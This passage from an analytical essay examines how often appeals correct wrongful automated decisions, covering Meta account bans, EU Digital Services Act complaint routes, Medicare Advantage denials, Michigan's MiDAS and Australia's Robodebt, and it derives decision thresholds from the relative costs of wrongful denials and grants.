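The case drew more than 750 public comments that met the Board's terms, mostly from users who did not understand their bans or thought them wrong. In response, the Board set out principles for all platforms. It said users should be able to find out which rule they broke and what part automation played. They should be able to explain their side in writing when they appeal, and to see the reasons and reach the appeal page even after losing the account. The Board does not consider an appeal effective if it sends the same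 decision through the same automated process with the same inputs.

The Board also wants platforms to prioritize human review in "edge cases", especially where one violation can end an account. This seems too narrow to me. The software may misjudge an account with high confidence, in which case nobody will treat it as an edge case. It would be safer to base human review on the severity of the penalty, so that a person reviews every permanent ban for a single violation. SMEX, a digital rights group for West Asia and North Africa, similarly asked the Board for at least one meaningful human review on appeal for every user, whatever the violation.

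The Board's list of data that platforms should publish also omits how many bans they reverse and how many a random audit finds to be wrong, so the public could not learn a platform's error rate from it. The list covers how many accounts platforms disable, under which rules, in which regions, and how many at a government's request.

When the Oversight Board took the case in January, Meta promised to carry out the decision. The Board upheld the ban and made no formal recommendations, so Meta could keep that promise without changing its process. According to WMAR-2 News, Meta says it has updated its AI-powered account recovery to make appeals faster and more consistent. More consistent appeals are an improvement only if the first answer was right. Meta has since referred a second ban to the Board, over the Romanian profile picture, and the Board expects to make formal recommendations in future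 account cases.

### Complaint rights in the European Union

Users in the European Union have rights that do not depend on Meta's goodwill. Under Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform must let users complain, free of charge, about a decision to suspend or close their account for at least six months after it. The platform must decide under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". It must also give its reasons and tell the user about other ways to seek redress. (The Act exempts small companies from these duties.)

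If the complaint fails, Article 21 lets the user take it to an outside dispute body that a national regulator has certified as independent and expert. The user pays nothing or a nominal fee, and the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and the user can still go to court.

A user who reports illegal content can also use both routes if the platform decides to leave it up. A threatened journalist in the EU could therefore challenge a refusal to act without knowing anyone at the company. Ninety days is far too long to wait for action on a death threat, though, so this route can correct a refusal but can't replace a quick first decision.

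The main weakness is that the outside dispute body can't bind the platform, which must engage with it in good faith but may decline to follow its ruling. Suppose that 20 of 100 wrongly banned users go to a dispute body, which finds for 16 of them, and the platform restores 8. The correction rate from this route is 0.08, not 0.16, because only restored accounts count as corrected. The body may also lack evidence, because the platform holds the account's history and may not send it.

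When platforms don't cooperate, the bodies' reversal rates are hard to interpret. If a body closes 100 disputes, decides 40 for the user by default because the platform sent nothing, and finds for the user in 24 of the 60 it could examine, it will report that users won 64%. In the cases with evidence, they won 40%. Neither figure is the platform's error rate, for the reasons given in the second section, but the 40% is a better guide to its decisions because most of the wins in the 64% came from its failure to cooperate.

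The Act requires platforms to publish much of what an outsider would need to judge their enforcement. Their transparency reports must give the number of complaints and reversals, the outcomes of disputes taken to outside bodies, the share of those outcomes the platforms carried out, and indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. Meta publishes such reports for Facebook. A regulator should ask whether a platform calculated its error rate from complaints or from a random sample.

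A ban can still be practically final for users who don't know about these rights. Hanson ran her business from Portugal, where the Act applies. Article 20 would not allow a fully automated refusal of her complaint, and a message that she could not request another review was misleading if it didn't mention the outside bodies. Yassmine Boussihmed, who runs a dress shop in Eindhoven, lost her shop's Instagram account in April 2025 and recovered it only when the BBC asked about her.

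Elsewhere, users depend mostly on whatever process the platform offers. Ault paid US$14.99 for a Meta Verified subscription because she believed it would get her human support. She got another chatbot, which closed her ticket. SMEX belongs to Meta's trusted partner programme, whose members are supposed to have direct contact with the company. Yet it says that Meta left several of its requests unanswered in 2025 and that some accounts stayed suspended indefinitely. It also quotes Meta's statement on a help page that it cannot restore accounts disabled for severe violations. Meta has restored several, usually after a journalist called, so it is technically able to do so.

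During Brazil's 2026 presidential election, the electoral court ordered Meta to treat both candidates equally or pay a daily fine. Meta told the court that it provided human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts. Two campaigns are much easier to serve than billions of users, but a platform that can promise review within two hours under pressure could promise a wrongly accused teacher review within a week.

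### Suspension before deletion

A platform can act quickly on weak evidence and still correct its mistakes if it suspends the account first and deletes nothing until a person has reviewed it. Suspension immediately hides the threat or suspected abuse, as the journalist needed, and keeps the photographs, messages and followers in storage, as Hanson and Ault needed. The platform no longer needs a single threshold that is both low enough to protect victims and high enough to justify destroying someone's account.

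The Oversight Board criticises Meta for having no penalty for grave violations between its ordinary strikes system and a permanent ban. It says that a long but time-limited suspension may be fairer where there are mitigating factors. For lesser violations, it proposes a read-only mode in which people can see their account but not post. The Digital Services Act also uses time-limited suspensions. It requires platforms to warn people who frequently post manifestly illegal content and then suspend them for a reasonable period, but lets platforms set stricter terms for serious crimes.

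The Board's idea needs adapting for suspected child abuse, because a suspension that expires automatically would let an offender return. The suspension should instead last until a reviewer has decided the case, and the review should have a deadline. The platform should then keep the account's data long enough to allow an appeal and any outside dispute. In the EU, that means at least the six months in which users may complain, plus the time any dispute takes. The platform can let only investigators access illegal images while allowing the user to download the rest of the data.

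Even a temporary suspension does harm. Duncan Edmonstone, who has stage four lung cancer, lost his online support groups for 12 days in 2025 before Meta reinstated him. No Kings lost its page for only about 90 minutes, but this was at the height of a national day of protest, and its organisers waited several hours for full access. When an account is most needed on a particular day, even a quick correction can come too late. Restoring an account also doesn't withdraw an accusation. Meta reports apparent child exploitation to a US clearing house that passes cases to the police, so if it has sent a mistaken report, it should also send a correction.

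Reviewing every flagged account by hand is expensive, and the usual objection is that no company could afford it. In the base-rate example, 10,899 of 10 million accounts are flagged. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 1,800 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. At the same rate, a platform with 3 billion accounts would need about 300 people for each year's worth of flags, and more if two reviewers examined the hardest cases. The expense falls as the detector improves, because it flags fewer innocent accounts. If the reviewers fall behind, the platform should restore the accounts with the weakest evidence against them first and keep the rest suspended, with their data intact, until someone has reviewed them.

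## Benefit and health-cover denials: appeals that exist but are rarely used

Patients who are refused cover can usually appeal, but most never do. While a suspended account can stay suspended until someone reviews it, a patient leaving hospital needs a bed that week.

### Why people let a denial stand

Some appeal deadlines are too short for the people who have to meet them. In Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, a patient in a nursing facility may get only two days' notice that cover will end. To get a fast outside review, the patient has to ask by noon on the day before cover ends. Someone recovering from a stroke may need a relative to understand the notice and request the review in that time.

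Other people receive a notice but can't act on it. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that Michigan's Auditor General found the state's unemployment agency needed to explain better why it had accused people of fraud. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how some people in Australia who received government debt letters could not respond because of disadvantage, disability or distress.

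Waiting for an appeal also costs money. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports that when insurers at first refused care after a hospital stay, that care came five to six days late on average. Many patients pay a daily charge for the extra time in hospital. Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility in 2023, so few families can pay for one themselves and then appeal.

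These obstacles help explain why so few people appeal, which Shavell's model of appeals would not predict. Someone with $16,000 of care at stake and a 95% chance of winning should expect $15,200 from a free appeal. The US health department's inspector general found in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) that insurers reversed 95% of the nursing-facility denials that people appealed in June 2024, but that patients and their doctors appealed only 18% of such denials. The other 82% may have included weaker cases, and some patients will have found care elsewhere, but it is hard to believe that more than four in five had no case worth a free appeal.

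### Medicare Advantage appeals in figures

More than half of the people in Medicare now get their cover from private insurers through Medicare Advantage plans. These insurers require prior authorisation for some services, meaning they must approve the treatment before they will pay for it. In 2024 they decided nearly 53 million requests and refused 4.1 million of them in full or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed.

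Multiplying the two figures gives the share of all denials that appeals reversed, 0.115 × 0.807, or about 9.3%. To calculate a correction rate, we also need the share of denials that were wrong, which nobody has published. The table uses four possible values for that share.

| Share of denials that were wrong | Wrong, per 1,000 denials | Reversed on appeal | Left uncorrected | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
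| 9.3% | 93 | 93 | 0 | 100% |
| 20% | 200 | 93 | 107 | 46% |
| 50% | 500 | 93 | 407 | 19% |
| 80.7% | 807 | 93 | 714 | 12% |

The first row shows the case where everyone who was wrongly denied appealed and won, and the last shows the case where denials that nobody appealed were wrong as often as those that people did appeal. The truth is probably somewhere between. If 20% of denials were wrong, about 440,000 wrongful denials went uncorrected in 2024. If half were wrong, about 1.7 million did.

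The calculation counts every reversal, even a partial one, as the full correction of a real mistake, which makes appeals look more effective than they were. It also leaves out other corrections, such as when an independent reviewer overrules the insurer or a doctor submits a new request with better paperwork, so it understates how many mistakes were corrected overall.

If these appeals disappeared, an insurer in the 20% row would have to cut its wrongful denials by 46% to leave patients no worse off. An insurer in the 50% row would have to cut them by only 19%, because appeals were correcting so few of its mistakes.

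Insurers have published figures for 2025, but these omit the share of denials that people appealed, so 2024 is still the latest year that allows the calculation. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in 2025. That doesn't necessarily mean the rate has fallen from 80.7%, because the new figure covers only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests, and KFF weighted it by enrolment.

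### What a 95% reversal rate shows

The inspector general's figures for three kinds of care after hospital show how misleading a reversal rate can be.

| Type of care | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of all denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 36% | 36% | 13% |

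Appeals reversed a similar share of all denials for each of the three types of decision. Nursing-facility decisions look far worse than the other two if judged only by the share of appeals that succeeded, because people appealed those denials about half as often.

A high reversal rate can also reflect the consequences of upholding a denial. If a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own denial on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there harms the plan's public quality rating. KFF suggests that insurers may therefore prefer to give way on the few denials that people appeal. Some initial requests may also have lacked documents that the doctor later supplied. Insurers reverse less often where there is no automatic outside review. They overturn 47% of appealed denials in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43% in the insurance marketplaces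 set up by the Affordable Care Act.

When an insurer reverses a denial on appeal, it helps the patient who appealed, but no outsider rules on the reason for the denial. The insurer can use the same reason to deny the next patient, who will probably not appeal.

### nH Predict and the case against UnitedHealth

The contractor naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, processed half of the nursing-facility requests that the inspector general examined. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for requests that insurers processed themselves. When patients appealed naviHealth's denials, insurers reversed 97%.

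naviHealth also developed nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing them with earlier patients. In a class action filed in Minnesota in November 2023, the families of two patients who had died allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates to end care against doctors' advice. They allege that more than 90% of denials were reversed when patients appealed and that only about 0.2% of policyholders ever do. UnitedHealth says that the tool guides care planning and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge let the claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith go ahead and dismissed the others. He did not decide whether the allegations were true.

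The official findings neither prove nor disprove them. The inspector general counted all of naviHealth's nursing-facility denials, so we can't tell from the figures whether nH Predict caused any of them. The figures also cover requests for admission, whereas the tool is mainly used to estimate how long someone should stay.

The allegation and the official figures differ greatly on how often people appeal. If 0.2% of people appealed and 90% won, appeals would reverse about 2 denials in 1,000. At the 18% appeal rate found for nursing-facility admissions, with 95% succeeding, they would reverse 171. Appeals would have almost no effect on how accurate the tool needs to be in the first case, but some effect in the second. An insurer should therefore measure appeals separately for each type of decision the tool supports.

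### A clinician's signature

Several US states have responded by requiring a clinician to make the final decision. Since January 2025, for example, California has required a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to decide whether care is medically necessary, so an insurer cannot leave a denial to software alone.

This may not do much by itself. Federal rules already required a physician or other suitable professional to review a Medicare Advantage denial on medical grounds before the insurer issued it. Those rules were in force in June 2024, yet insurers reversed 95% of that month's nursing-facility refusals that patients appealed. Either the professionals were wrong, or they lacked documents, or the insurers gave way on denials they still thought correct. A state law that adds a signature would fix none of these problems unless the person signing has the full file and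 enough time to read it (a later section considers how much time that takes).

### The WISeR trial

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, has long required prior authorisation for only a few services. In January 2026 it began a trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for services that Medicare considers vulnerable to fraud or overuse, including skin substitutes for chronic wounds and implanted nerve stimulators. A clinician has to review any refusal, but the companies earn a share of the spending they prevent.

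A wrongful refusal saves as much money as a correct one, so lower spending would not show that the trial has worked. Appeals are unlikely to show how many refusals were wrong, because few people appeal. In 2022, the latest year with comparable figures, people appealed 6.4% of traditional Medicare's prior-authorisation refusals and won 28.7% of those appeals, so appeals reversed fewer than 2% of refusals. For medical equipment, people appealed only 1.5% of refusals but won nearly two-thirds of the time. Doctors can also correct and resubmit a request, which may get many patients covered without an appeal. An evaluation would therefore need to count successful resubmissions too, then find out how many of the remaining refusals were wrong.

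### MiDAS: fraud findings by computer

Michigan is one of the few places where officials later checked decisions that nobody had appealed. From October 2013 to August 2015, a computer system called MiDAS identified suspected fraud in unemployment claims and assessed penalties, often with no staff involved. It flagged 53,633 cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

*Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (Michigan Building Trades, 2017) reports that the first official review found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, an error rate of 93%. This well-known figure covers only some of the cases. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the results for everyone who had received a fraud penalty in those 22 months and had not appealed.

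| | Decided by computer | Referred to an investigator | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unappealed cases reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 | 62,784 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% | 70% |
| Approximate number reversed | 34,200 | 9,900 | 44,100 |

Another 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, had already gone through appeals. Even if all of those people had been wrongly accused and had won, appeals would have corrected only about 10% of the wrongful fraud findings. A more realistic estimate may be 4%. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency's decisions of all kinds. At that rate, appeals in fraud cases would have corrected about 2,000 wrongful findings, and the other 96% would have stood until the agency reviewed them.

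According to the agency, most of the reversed cases involved people who had received money they weren't entitled to but had not meant to commit fraud. This complicates the error rate, because a person could still owe the debt when the fraud accusation was false. The distinction mattered because the penalty for fraud could be four times the overpayment. Someone who had honestly misunderstood a form and owed $1,000 could be billed $5,000 before interest.

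Few people appealed, partly because many did not know there was anything to appeal. The system often sent its questions to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they were back at work, and it could treat a missing reply as grounds for a fraud finding. The state then took the money from wages and tax refunds, as Associated Press' *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases* (2017) describes. By the time someone noticed a missing refund, the deadline for an appeal had often passed.

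The agency stopped issuing automated fraud findings in August 2015 but took two more years to finish reviewing the old ones. It refunded more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people, about $520 each, and in February 2019 was still looking for roughly 500 who had not claimed their money, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019). The refunds did not compensate anyone for a bankruptcy or a lost home. In 2022 the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action.

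### Robodebt: an average that nobody earned

Some of Michigan's mistakes occurred because employers had reported wages by the quarter, and the system treated people as having earned money in weeks when they were unemployed. Australia's national debt-collection scheme was based on a similar mistake.

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme took income data from the tax office, spread it evenly over fortnights and compared the result with what people had reported while on benefits. If the averaged figure was higher, the government asked the person to explain. Anyone who did not explain the difference owed a debt (Federal Court of Australia, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, 2026).

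A person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the second half. In this simplified example, the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
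| Benefit paid | None claimed | A$600 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | None claimed | A$600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | A$150 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$450 |

The person earned A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, an average of A$1,000. At that income the benefit would be A$600 minus half of A$900, or A$150. The system would therefore calculate an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits and bill the person A$5,850, even though they reported everything correctly and owe nothing.

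Averaging gives the right answer for anyone with a steady wage, so testing the method on steady earners would not have revealed the fault. It can also err in a person's favour. Someone on this benefit all year who earned A$2,600 in one fortnight and nothing else should lose that fortnight's A$600 payment, but averaging would spread the wages across the year and leave every payment intact. The scheme looked for overpayments, so it pursued only the errors that appeared to leave people in debt.

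According to the Royal Commission report quoted in LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, officials had used averaging before, but "relatively seldom, usually by agreement with the recipient", and alongside other evidence. Robodebt was meant to apply it to more than 850,000 possible overpayments. Averaging worked worst for students and casual workers, who were also among the people most likely to need benefits for part of a year. Justice Bernard Murphy wrote in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) that the problem should have been obvious to the senior officials and minister responsible.

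### Why winning appeals did not stop Robodebt

People who appealed against Robodebt could win, and the scheme continued anyway. A member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, Terry Carney, gave the first of five decisions explaining why averaging was unlawful in March 2017. The Royal Commission counted 424 cases in which the tribunal rejected its use, according to the Australian Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the transcript of a parliamentary answer by the minister Bill Shorten. (Shorten was attacking the previous government, but the count is the commission's.)

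The department accepted the result in each case and kept averaging for everyone else, although it could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier, where decisions were public. Because the first tier did not publish its decisions, the public didn't know how many there were or what they contained. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the commission's finding that this "shielded" the department from bad publicity.

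The appeals therefore failed in a way that the correction formula does not capture. The tribunal seems to have been good at identifying the mistake, so *c* was high for the people who reached it. But the 424 cases amounted to about one for every 1,000 people affected, and each ruling helped only the person who brought the case, when it should have corrected hundreds of thousands of debts.

Other safeguards also failed. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, quotes the commissioner's dismay that the Ombudsman, the information commissioner and other institutional checks did not present "any hindrance to the Scheme's continuance".

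The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. Almost nine in ten people accused of a debt paid something towards it, and that share is a better measure of how final these decisions were than whether people could appeal to a tribunal.

In 2020 the government reduced the debts based on averaging to zero, and in 2022 it paid about A$112 million under a first class-action settlement. Evidence from the Royal Commission then led to a claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly acted unlawfully. The government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, and the court approved the settlement in June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says fixed payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027. Payments to people who choose an individual assessment should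 begin in mid-2028, so someone who received a false debt in 2015 could wait 13 years. According to AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, Robodebt has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, which exceeds the debts it claimed.

Repayment could not undo all the harm. The 2026 settlement includes people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone accused of a debt, because the court accepted that many deaths were connected to the scheme.

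### Why one faulty rule repeats its mistake

Officials make mistakes for different reasons, such as misreading a payslip, being tired, or being too strict about missed appointments. If 100 officials each decide 500 claims and get 2% wrong, their 1,000 mistakes will be scattered among all kinds of people. A computer system that decides the same 50,000 claims with one faulty rule can have the same error rate, but all its mistakes will affect people with the feature that the rule handles badly, such as irregular earnings. The system is 98% accurate on average, but its accuracy for that group may be close to zero.

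Appeals are slow to reveal a faulty rule. Suppose the rule wrongly denies 1,000 people a month, 2% of them appeal and each appeal takes six months. The rule will have harmed 6,000 people before the first 20 rulings arrive. If ten adjudicators share those 20 cases, each will see two, mixed in with dozens of unrelated ones. Each may correctly record that the claimant won because she supplied her payslips, but not that she had to supply them because of the faulty rule.

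The agency can shorten the delay by recording which rule or model produced each reversed decision and investigating as soon as the same one appears several times. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that the responsible departments identify important tribunal decisions and bring them to senior officials, and that the tribunal's replacement publish them. It also recommended that staff stop collecting a debt while someone is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows them to continue. Pausing collection would have limited the damage even if nobody had noticed the pattern.

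The commission also wanted agencies to disclose the rules behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them. This would work well for a rule like averaging, because anyone who has had an irregular job can see the flaw before a victim appeals. It works less well for a model that has learned patterns from past cases. Even an expert may be unable to predict whom such a model will treat unfairly, so someone has to test it and count the mistakes for each group.

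Amsterdam did this with a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. In early tests, the model wrongly flagged migrants more often than other people, so its developers adjusted the training data. In a live trial in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead, and the city abandoned it. Appeals would have been almost useless for finding this bias. The model only chose whom to investigate, and an applicant who faced extra questions had no way of knowing that others did not. (A later section explains how random audits can find such errors.)

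One advantage of identical errors is that an agency can find and correct them together. Once it knows a rule is wrong, it can reopen every case the rule decided, as Michigan did for people who had never appealed, and repay the money without asking each person to prove the mistake again. To do this, the agency needs a record of which version of the system decided each case and what information it used. An agency that expects few appeals should keep those records from the first day and promise in advance to reopen every affected case, because most of the people it wrongly refuses will never appeal.

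## Setting the error limit

When nobody can correct a wrongful denial, the decision-maker should be surer before denying a claim. How much surer depends on how much harm wrongful denials and wrongful approvals each do, and on how many wrongful denials appeals used to overturn.

### The decision threshold

Suppose a claim has a probability *p* of deserving denial. Let *D* be the cost of a wrongful denial and *G* the cost of a wrongful grant. Denying the claim has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*D*, and granting it has an expected cost of *pG*. Denial does less harm on average when (1 − *p*)*D* is smaller than *pG*, which means:

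*p* > *D*/(*D* + *G*)

If a wrongful denial is ten times as bad as a wrongful grant, *D* is 10, *G* is 1 and the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. The decision-maker should deny the claim only if it is more than 91% likely to deserve denial.

Appeals lower this threshold because they reverse some wrongful denials. If they reverse 30% of wrongful denials at no cost, the expected cost of a wrongful denial falls from 10 to 7, and the threshold is 7/8, or 87.5%. If they reverse 90%, the cost falls to 1 and the threshold to 50%. Removing appeals therefore raises the threshold by about 3 percentage points in the first case and 41 in the second.

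Even a 3-point difference can change many decisions. Suppose 100 claims are each 88% likely to deserve denial. Denying them all produces 12 wrongful denials, for a loss of 120, while granting them all produces 88 wrongful grants, for a loss of 88. Without an appeal, the agency should therefore grant them. With the weak appeal, only 8.4 of the 12 wrongful denials would last on average, which reduces the loss from denying to 84, so the agency should deny them all.

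### The cost of waiting

People usually suffer while they wait for a correction. If *k* is the share of wrongful denials that appeals undo, and *W* is the harm that remains after a late correction, the expected harm from a wrongful denial is *D*(1 − *k*) + *Wk*. The last column of the table uses *W* = 2.

| Wrongful denials undone on appeal | Threshold if correction is free | Threshold if waiting costs 2 |
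|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 91% |
| 30% | 87.5% | 88% |
| 60% | 80% | 84% |
| 90% | 50% | 74% |

The judges in *Mathews v. Eldridge* disagreed about the size of *W*. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that a disabled worker who won his appeal would receive full back pay, so all he stood to lose was uninterrupted income while he waited. It accepted that a decision after a hearing came more than a year after the payments stopped, but thought that other income or public assistance would usually support him until then. Justice Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that the Eldridges' furniture had been repossessed, that the whole family was sleeping in one bed, and that they had lost their home to foreclosure, which back pay would not have reversed.

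If the harm can't be undone at all, *W* equals *D* and the threshold is 91%, however good the appeal is. For example, a refusal that sends someone back to persecution before the tribunal decides the appeal needs as much certainty as a refusal that can't be appealed.

Under *Mathews*, US courts decide how much procedure a person is owed by weighing the private interest at stake, the risk of error together with the probable value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost. These factors roughly match the terms used here, since the private interest determines *D* and *W*. The Court ruled for the government partly because Eldridge could still have a hearing "before the denial of his claim becomes final". An agency that offers no later hearing therefore can't rely on the result in *Mathews* to justify limited procedure at the start.

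### Raising the threshold or raising accuracy

Raising the threshold prevents some wrongful denials but produces more wrongful grants. In the example of the 100 doubtful claims, granting them all prevents 12 wrongful denials and produces 88 wrongful grants. The agency could avoid both kinds of mistake by obtaining the missing payslips and identifying the 12 valid claims, but it would have to pay for the extra work.

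Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, warns that a single reform often both improves accuracy and shifts outcomes in one side's favour. For example, giving poor criminal defendants money for investigators gives the court better information, but the investigators look for evidence that helps the defence, so it becomes harder to convict anyone, including the guilty. Similarly, a second check on AI-assisted denials, with no check on grants, will find some real mistakes but also let through some claims that deserved denial. An operator that wants only the gain in accuracy can compensate by slightly lowering the amount of evidence needed for denial.

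Higher stakes don't automatically justify a higher threshold either. As Kaplow notes, multiplying the harm from each kind of mistake by the same factor doesn't change the balance between them. If *D* and *G* both double, the threshold stays at 91%, but preventing either mistake is worth twice as much, which is a reason to spend more on accuracy.

This explains why finality affects arbitration and asylum so differently. When one building firm wrongly loses $50,000, another wrongly gains it, so errors in either direction do about the same harm and the threshold is 50%. An appeal open to both sides reduces both harms equally, so removing it leaves the threshold at 50%. But if the appeal would have corrected 30% of mistakes on each side, then without it, each mistake the arbitrator avoids prevents 43% more harm (1 divided by 0.7). Any adjustment for finality therefore has to be to the required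 accuracy rather than the threshold. In a consumer case, where losing $1,000 may hurt the customer far more than the company, the two errors do unequal harm and the threshold should move too.

### A threshold is not an error rate

Saying that a wrongful denial is "ten times as bad" as a wrongful grant does not set a target of ten wrongful grants for each wrongful denial. DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, shows that a 91% threshold does not generally produce that ratio. The idea of such a ratio goes back to the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

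Suppose two tools assess the same 1,000 claims, of which 500 deserve denial, and both use a 91% threshold.

| | Cautious tool | Sharper tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claims scored 99% likely to deserve denial | 400 | 500 |
| Claims scored 50% | 200 | 0 |
| Claims scored 1% | 400 | 500 |
| Wrongful denials | 4 | 5 |
| Wrongful grants | 104 | 5 |
| Wrongful grants per wrongful denial | 26 | 1 |

A regulator who required at least ten wrongful grants for every wrongful denial would reject the more accurate tool, even though it makes 10 mistakes and the cautious tool makes 108. An error limit should therefore cap each kind of mistake separately rather than set a ratio between them.

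Because the threshold allows no denial that is more than 9% likely to be wrong, fewer than 9% of all denials should be wrong. This holds only if the scores are true probabilities, so that about 91 of every 100 claims scored at 91% deserve denial. Many tools produce scores that look like probabilities but aren't. The hypothetical child-abuse detector in the section on account bans was 99.9% accurate, but an account it flagged was only 8% likely to belong to an offender.

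### Where the formula fits

Kaplow argues that weighing the harms of the two errors in this way suits decisions about the future, such as whether to license a driver. An examiner should require more certainty before licensing someone who will carry hazardous substances than before licensing an ordinary motorist. He extends a similar analysis to eligibility for disability benefits, and it also seems to fit asylum, where the main question is what will happen to the person next.

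Punishment is different because it also affects people who are never accused. A lower threshold deters more wrongdoers, but it also frightens more innocent people out of harmless activities. Kaplow calls the second effect chilling, and thinks the best threshold for a sanction depends mainly on these two effects. An account ban is a mixed case, like the loss of a driving licence, because it both punishes past conduct and prevents future harm. If a platform bans parents by mistake, others may stop posting pictures of their children's football matches, and a count of wrongful bans doesn't include this harm.

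The formula can still give different results for a suspension and a ban. At 8% certainty, a permanent ban would be justified only if banning an innocent user did less than about 9% as much harm as leaving an offender active. That assumption is hard to defend when the ban destroys someone's business or comes with an accusation of child abuse, but the same assumption about a two-day suspension that a person then reviews is much easier to defend.

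### Who chooses the ratio

The ten-to-one ratio is a convention, and Kaplow shows how little sense it makes in other settings, such as medicine. A doctor deciding whether to operate would ask what the disease does to people who have it and what the operation does to people who don't. No doctor would start from a rule that it is better to leave ten sick patients untreated than to operate on one healthy person.

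The refugee lawyer Hilary Evans Cameron thinks asylum law has never properly made this choice. In the lecture *Toward ‘fair, transparent and protection-sensitive' credibility judgments*, Evans Cameron (2019) explains that the law has three ways of allocating doubt. A standard of proof sets how certain the decision-maker must be, a burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced, and a presumption sets what the decision-maker assumes at the start. The drafters of the Refugee Convention left all three to individual states.

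In *Refugee Law's Fact-Finding Crisis*, Evans Cameron bases her argument for favouring the claimant on an unusual feature of refugee status. A person becomes a refugee by meeting the definition, whether or not any government recognises it. An innocent man convicted of a crime is legally guilty until someone overturns the verdict, but a state that wrongly refuses a refugee and sends her home has broken its obligations from that moment. Since no state can avoid every mistake, Evans Cameron reads the ban on returning refugees as requiring states to design their decisions so that doubt favours the claimant.

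She gives no number, because arguments over whether Blackstone should have said five, ten or a hundred have been a distraction. Her rule is that wrongly refusing a claim is much worse than wrongly accepting one. A person can apply that rule without a figure, but software with a cut-off can't, so whoever sets the cut-off has chosen a ratio, perhaps without noticing. If the software denies a claim only when the probability that it is invalid is at least *p*, the ratio is *p*/(1 − *p*). A cut-off of 80% therefore treats a wrongful denial as 4 times as bad as a wrongful grant, 95% as 19 times, and 99% as 99 times. Anyone judging such a system should ask for the cut-off, work out the ratio and ask who approved it.

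The threshold matters most where accuracy is hard to improve. Evans Cameron studied hundreds of Canadian refusals and found that about 85% included a finding that the claimant was not credible. In about three-quarters of those, credibility was the only issue in dispute. Yet people who judge a stranger's honesty from nervousness or hesitation do only slightly better than chance. Just under two-thirds of the findings against claimants relied partly on how they had responded to danger, for instance by waiting three weeks to flee. But research shows that people often push familiar risks to the back of their minds. A model trained on these refusals could learn the same mistaken assumptions, and using a more powerful model might only reproduce them more closely.

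### Should AI meet a stricter standard than people?

The correction formula supports a stricter standard when a tool replaces both the staff and the appeal. For the benefits agency in the second section, that meant an error limit of 7% rather than the staff's 10%. In *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, Hasday (2025) considers the objection that a baseball league that programs its automated umpire badly will do more damage than any one human umpire could. He doesn't think this defeats the case for automation, but it is also a good reason for caution about a faulty rule that nobody can appeal.

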